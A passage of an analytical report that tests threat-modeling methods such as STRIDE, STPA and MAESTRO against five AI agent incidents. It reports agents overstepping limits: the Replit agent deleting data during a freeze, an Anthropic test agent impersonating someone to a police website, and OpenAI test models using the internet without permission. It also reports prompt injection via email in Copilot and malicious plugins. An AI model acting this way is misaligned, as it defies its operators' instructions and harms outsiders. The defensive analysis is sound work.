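EchoLeak closely resembles the price-list attack on the office assistant, so checking it against the lists would probably have given similar results. MAESTRO's entry on tool misuse would have pointed an analyst to the right kind of attack. An analyst using STRIDE or STPA would have identified the risk of leaking confidential data, but would have needed some knowledge of prompt injection to trace the leak to an email.

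STPA is much stronger on the Replit deletion. "Delete" is a control action, and issuing it during a freeze is plainly unsafe. The analyst would then ask what enforces the freeze. If it is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, the weakness is obvious, even to an analyst who doesn't know why a model might ignore that sentence. Neither STRIDE nor MAESTRO leads naturally to this question, because the agent was using access it legitimately had.

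The two test incidents show a different limitation of architecture-based methods, because the victims were outsiders. On a data-flow diagram, outsiders are external entities, which the analyst checks mainly as possible sources of spoofed or deniable actions. In the Philadelphia case, the agent was the impostor and the police website was the target. An analyst protecting Anthropic's systems could complete every row for the test and find nothing wrong, because nothing happened to those systems. A hazard-based analysis can include harm to outsiders, but only if someone lists it as a loss, as Doshi and colleagues did for their calendar agent.

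OpenAI's test is a relatively easy case for STRIDE. The company was asking its models to attack software, so any threat model would have treated them as attackers and examined the boundary around them. OpenAI evidently considered this, since it isolated the environment. A STRIDE analysis would probably have confirmed a risk the company already knew about.

STPA would have added the risk that the command to stop the test comes too late or not at all. The STPA that Carlucci and colleagues published in June 2026, before the main attack, provides some evidence for this because it included a late stop command. They were studying a different use of agents, so they did not predict this incident, but their analysis is the closest thing to a dated STPA result for any of the five.

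### Why a published warning was not enough

Microsoft both compiled its taxonomy and sold Copilot. Its staff had shown an email assistant obeying a stranger's message, and within about two months outside researchers demonstrated a similar weakness in Copilot. Copilot was probably still vulnerable because nobody had a dependable fix, since prompt injection still worked for Microsoft's own testers a year later. It seems unlikely that the product team didn't know about the risk, though the people who write a taxonomy may have little contact with those who ship a product.

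The Philadelphia case has a similar connection, because Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who helped write the 2016 list, later co-founded Anthropic. Here a fix did exist, since the test could have used copies of web pages. Live pages are more realistic and need less preparation, and the test's designers evidently relied on written prohibitions to restrain the agent. The Replit agent also had written instructions. Both cases support enforcing limits in software where the consequences matter, although the police tip shows that someone still has to think of the right limit.

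According to Axios, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, 11 days before the main attack began, and on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. About a month before that alert, an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A more detailed risk list would have done little to help the on-call staff. They needed a rule, set in advance, for which alerts end a test, so that nobody had to weigh a strange signal against losing a long run.

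OpenClaw users had hardly any time to act on OWASP's supply-chain entry. Even a user who had read it in December would have needed a way to check plugins by late January, and the framework became popular faster than anyone could vet its marketplace. When software spreads this quickly, the marketplace's operator is better placed to act on a warning than thousands of separate users.

These five cases do not show that warnings are useless, since each became public because something went wrong or because researchers proved that it could. A developer who read the entry on excessive agency in 2024 and required approval before the delete command ran may have prevented a similar loss, and no registry would record it. Estimating fairly what a list prevents would require comparing failures at companies that acted on it with failures at similar companies that did not.
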